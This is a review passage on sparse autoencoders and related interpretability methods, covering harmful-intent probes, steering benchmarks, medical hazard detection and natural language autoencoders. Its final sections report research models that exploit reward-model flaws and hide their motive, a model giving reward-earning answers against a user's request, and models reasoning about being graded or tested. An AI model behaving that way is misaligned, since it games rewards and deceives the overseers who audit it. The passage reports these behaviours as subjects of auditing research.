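The researchers chose the practical task of detecting harmful intent in a user's request from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, so they hoped that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would do better on unfamiliar prompts, such as new jailbreaks. But a linear probe on the full activation was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts, while no single feature was good enough. A classifier that combined about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on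 unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only part of the gap.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets. They made the task hard by using few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers built on SAE features sometimes beat ordinary methods on a particular dataset, but results did not consistently improve when the researchers could choose from both kinds of method instead of ordinary methods alone.

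This is less surprising given that, before the ReLU, a feature's strength is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. A probe can learn the same weights, or better ones, and it can also use whatever the SAE leaves in the reconstruction error. An SAE could still do better if its features were good enough units to keep a classifier from learning the wrong thing, as both teams had hoped.

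All this is about detection, so it doesn't show that features are bad at suppressing anything. It does matter for conditional clamps, which use features to decide when to act. A probe might make that decision better.

### Choosing features by what they do

The most important reply to AxBench is that it steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which mainly track patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on its output. Labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so they describe its role as an input feature. The researchers scored every feature on both roles and found that few score highly on both.

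A feature's output score measures how much turning the feature up raises the probability of the tokens that its decoder direction promotes. Discarding features with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three, which made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled data. Multiplying AxBench's SAE average of 0.165 by that factor would give a score between 0.33 and 0.50, which is above difference in means and below ReFT-r1.

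Some of this gain comes from dropping concepts. If the only feature labelled "lighthouses" has a low output score, the filter removes lighthouses from the test, which raises the average without improving steering towards lighthouses. This is fine for someone who wants to know whether a given feature can be trusted, but it doesn't help someone who needs to control one particular concept.

The distinction matters just as much for suppression. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features that are both active on the word "green" and both promote green-related tokens. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. Asked for the colour of grass, the model still answered "Green" when the researchers turned down the first feature, but answered "Red" when they turned down the second. The first feature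 turned out to concern colour codes. Turning it down changed the model's answer about the code for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when it was turned down. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature, 0.446 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes, and 0.355 when it was also given a list of the later features each one feeds into. These are preliminary results on a small set of deliberately confusing cases, but the usual way of labelling features was barely better than chance at picking the one to suppress.

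### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*, and claim in their subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. For each feature-tag pair, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicted whether the post had that tag. They dropped rare tags and any features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs.

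| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 Neuronpedia labels per layer | Stack Exchange tags |
| Choice of feature | The one with that label | The best matches between features and tags |
| Layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Intervention | Adding the decoder direction | Clamping the feature |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
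| Score | Harmonic mean of three ratings | The same |

With these choices, features in several of the forums steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. They scored far higher than the original SAE results and higher than AxBench reported for difference in means, but still lower than prompting.

Feature choice seems to account for much of the improvement. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen restored the old Neuronpedia labels on the features they had selected and compared those features with randomly chosen ones. The selected features still steered better. The output score itself and the use of SAEs with very few active features each made only a modest difference.

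Steering strength is a less convincing explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench applied one strength to all features, while they tuned it for each feature. But Wu and colleagues, who wrote AxBench, state that they also chose the best strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to make that choice, which should make it more reliable.

The new concepts were also easier. Prompting scored higher too when the target was a plain tag like "baseball" instead of an automatic description. The researchers reran prompting on the new concepts but took the LoRA score from AxBench, which tested LoRA on the old ones, so LoRA might also have scored higher on the new concepts. The fair comparison is therefore with prompting, which still did better than the features. The features nearly matched prompting on whether the concept appears at all, so most of the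 remaining gap comes from the harm that steering does to the rest of the reply.

They also question the scoring. They found that the judge had given a zero for the concept to some replies that were plainly about the target or something very close to it. This could lower any method's score.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with features in products. They call it "*controlled* damage" to the model, but consider it useful in research, where turning a feature up is a good way to check its label. They also think it is a little unfair to compare SAEs with prompting, because companies train chatbots to follow instructions. That is true, but someone choosing a method still needs to know which one works better.

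### Knowing about an error without fixing it

Steering a model towards baseball is harmless. Three studies from 2026 looked at whether features are dependable enough for more serious uses.

The first concerns medical advice. For *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), doctors labelled 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small chat model, detected only 65 of the 144. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, so the activations did contain information about the hazards. The researchers tried to make the model use that information.

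Researchers found 3,695 SAE features whose activity was associated with hazards and clamped the top 20 to their average strength on the hazards that the model had caught. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards, even at double the strength, and the doubled strength didn't change any of the 65 right answers either. They also steered with a form of difference in means, subtracting the average activation on missed hazards from the average on caught ones. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 right answers wrong.

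This result is weak evidence against SAEs because the SAE was a poor one. Basu and colleagues trained it on only about 63,000 tokens from the same 400 cases, whereas Bricken and colleagues had used 8 billion activations for a one-layer model. About 1,455 of its features were active on each token, far above the usual range of 20 to 200. Basu and colleagues also clamped the features to no more than twice their normal strength, while Templeton and colleagues had usually needed five to ten times the maximum. The vector that did better still left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a lower strength it corrected five and lost five, while a random direction corrected seven.

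A much larger study, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), used better SAEs, from the public Gemma Scope 2 release. It tested two small Gemma 3 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Features could predict fairly well whether the model was about to answer wrongly, but many tracked something superficial, such as which letter was correct or how the prompt was laid out. The researchers identified and excluded these by rewording the prompts and reordering the options, which left 55 features to test.

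They changed one feature at a time, setting it to zero, setting it to its average or turning it up. Changing selected features on the text of the question and the options turned a wrong answer into a right one in 0.189% of cases, compared with 0.058% for random active features, so the selected features did have some influence. But these changes also turned 36 right answers into wrong ones while correcting 35, and the same feature could push towards the right answer with one wording and away from it with another.

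Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted an existing method that picks features first by how directly they push towards a right or wrong answer, then by how well they predict errors. Its features shifted the model's preferences between answers much more strongly but corrected no more answers, and over 95% failed the check for superficial patterns. This was a severe test, because it changed single features in two small models, while other studies had to change dozens at once. Still, it shows that a feature's success at predicting errors is weak evidence that the feature is worth changing.

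In the third study, Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Anthropic's work on Llama 3.1 8B. Some features behaved as expected. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee. Turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

Another feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Someone who used this feature to suppress coffee would also have changed how the model writes about burials, which the label gave no reason to expect. Similarly, a feature for exposure to hazards was also active on camera exposure.

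Anthropic found that steering at strengths between −5 and 5 leaves general ability intact. Ronge and colleagues also rightly point out that a test of general ability can't distinguish a precise intervention from one that does almost nothing. Their own evidence is a set of examples, so it doesn't show how common bad labels are, but they are concerned that even a few failures were this easy to find.

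### Concepts nobody thought to look for

The other methods in AxBench need a concept before anyone can write a prompt, label examples or subtract averages. An SAE produces its features first and people name them afterwards, so it can turn up concepts nobody had thought to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and suggest that the two approaches could be combined, using an SAE to find a concept and a method trained on labelled examples to control it.

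Peng, Movva and colleagues put the same advice in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. OpenAI's discovery of the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o is a good example of the first use. Computing a difference in means between the model before and after its bad training would have given the researchers a direction, but no label for the concept it represented.

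Even this advantage has limits. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to look for misleading cues and wrong labels in datasets, which seemed promising, but they then got similar results with simple methods that didn't use an SAE. SAEs also miss many rare concepts. Single neurons are another alternative if they are as readable as recent work suggests.

### Descriptions in words

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that also finds concepts without requiring anyone to specify them in advance, but describes them in text. The method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation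 from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This is the same idea as an SAE, but with a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature strengths. The reward doesn't require the text to make sense, and in early runs it sometimes turned into gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of the text that produced each activation, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from normal language. The finished versions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

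These descriptions suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how someone would grade its work, a concept for which the SAE had no feature. They also helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

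Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the method with SAEs in an auditing game. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its motive. An AI auditor had to find that motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method's descriptions and in under 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive.

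The comparison somewhat favored the verbalizer, which started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about reward models. The SAE was trained from scratch on general text only. In earlier work, auditors with SAEs had succeeded when the SAE's training data included the relevant documents.

Researchers can also steer the model by editing the descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time, though some of the lines were strange. In another test, the model had learned from its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers when a user asked for an odd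 one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often than a random change to the activation did. The researchers don't present this as a better way to steer, and they didn't compare it with SAE features or prompting.

The descriptions are often wrong about details. One description of the couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens. The researchers check important findings with other tools, including SAE features. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. An SAE needs only one pass through its encoder, so it is still more practical for monitoring every token of a long conversation.

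It is harder to check what the descriptions imply about a model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the descriptions mention testing more often during actual tests than in ordinary use, and less often after someone makes the test more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation that only tracked how artificial a prompt sounds would change in the same way. Anthropic had the same problem with its SAE feature for "fake or suspicious content", and replacing short labels with sentences hasn't solved it.

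There is better evidence that the descriptions reveal information the model doesn't readily output. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

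Laboratories still develop SAEs. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after giving SAEs lower priority, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June present a new kind of SAE that works on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. For suppression, though, Anthropic now relies more on simple differences between prompts, as in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. People outside the laboratories also have more tools to choose from. By November 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) had added natural language autoencoders, attention heads from 37 models and 8.6 million individual neurons to its collection of SAE features.
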